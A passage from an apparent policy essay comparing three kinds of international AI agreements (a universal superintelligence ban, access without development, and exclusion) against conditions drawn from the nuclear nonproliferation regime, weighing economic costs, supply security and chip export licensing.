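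If AI mainly speeds up research, countries without it will also get some of the benefit. They can buy a new medicine or a better battery without having the model that helped design it, though they will pay the inventor's price.

The most useful evidence on which figures are closer to the truth would be a comparison of similar firms, some using the newest models and others using models about a year old. If their output differed by only a few per cent, access to older models would be nearly enough. It would also help to know whether productivity keeps rising in industries where almost every firm already uses AI, because a light-bulb effect would have faded there. Researchers should measure finished products and sales, since the studies of programmers show that counts of activity can be misleading.

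Data centres that already provided Chinese companies with more computing power than the new rule allows have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. How often the United States grants licences, and how it treats buyers in countries such as Brazil, will also be evidence of whether a country that is not a rival can count on the United States as a supplier.

### The three bargains compared

The table applies the four nuclear conditions to each kind of AI agreement.

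| Condition | Universal ban on superintelligence | Access without development | Exclusion from advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive uses can continue | Mostly, unless the limit is low | Yes | No |
| What a state gives up is a small part of the economy | True today, unknown later | Probably, since most of the economy uses AI and does not develop it | Unlikely to stay true |
| Civil supply is assured | Yes for existing models | Doubtful | No |
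| An ally can make up for lost security | Little need while the ban holds | Partly | Unlikely |

A universal ban on superintelligence would hardly affect today's income, but it might prevent a great deal of future growth from AI, especially if it also ruled out AI with general human ability. Still, no member would fall behind another because of the ban, so it would avoid the fear that dominated the West German debate in 1967. Governments would be giving up growth together in return for safety. They might accept that, but they should not expect it to be as cheap as the NPT was for Japan.

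Access without development is the closest match to the nuclear bargain, and it could be almost as cheap, because most of the gain from AI is likely to come from using it and a short lag costs little. Its weakness is that the supply could be cut off. South Korea has been able to tolerate American control over its nuclear fuel because nuclear power is a limited part of its economy and a reactor can run for more than a year between deliveries. A country whose offices, factories and armed forces all relied on foreign AI would be much more exposed. It could reduce the risk by keeping copies of the models in its own data centres and buying from more than one supplier, but it would also need a more specific promise of access than the one in Article IV.

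Exclusion fails almost every test. It would seldom be complete, because an excluded country could still download older models and smuggle some chips. Its loss would therefore probably fall between the second and third rows of the growth table, and its income could still be a tenth to nearly a half lower after 20 years. Even the low end of that range is close to the 12 per cent of income that Iran lost to sanctions between 2012 and 2015, and Iran did not give up its nuclear programme to avoid that loss.
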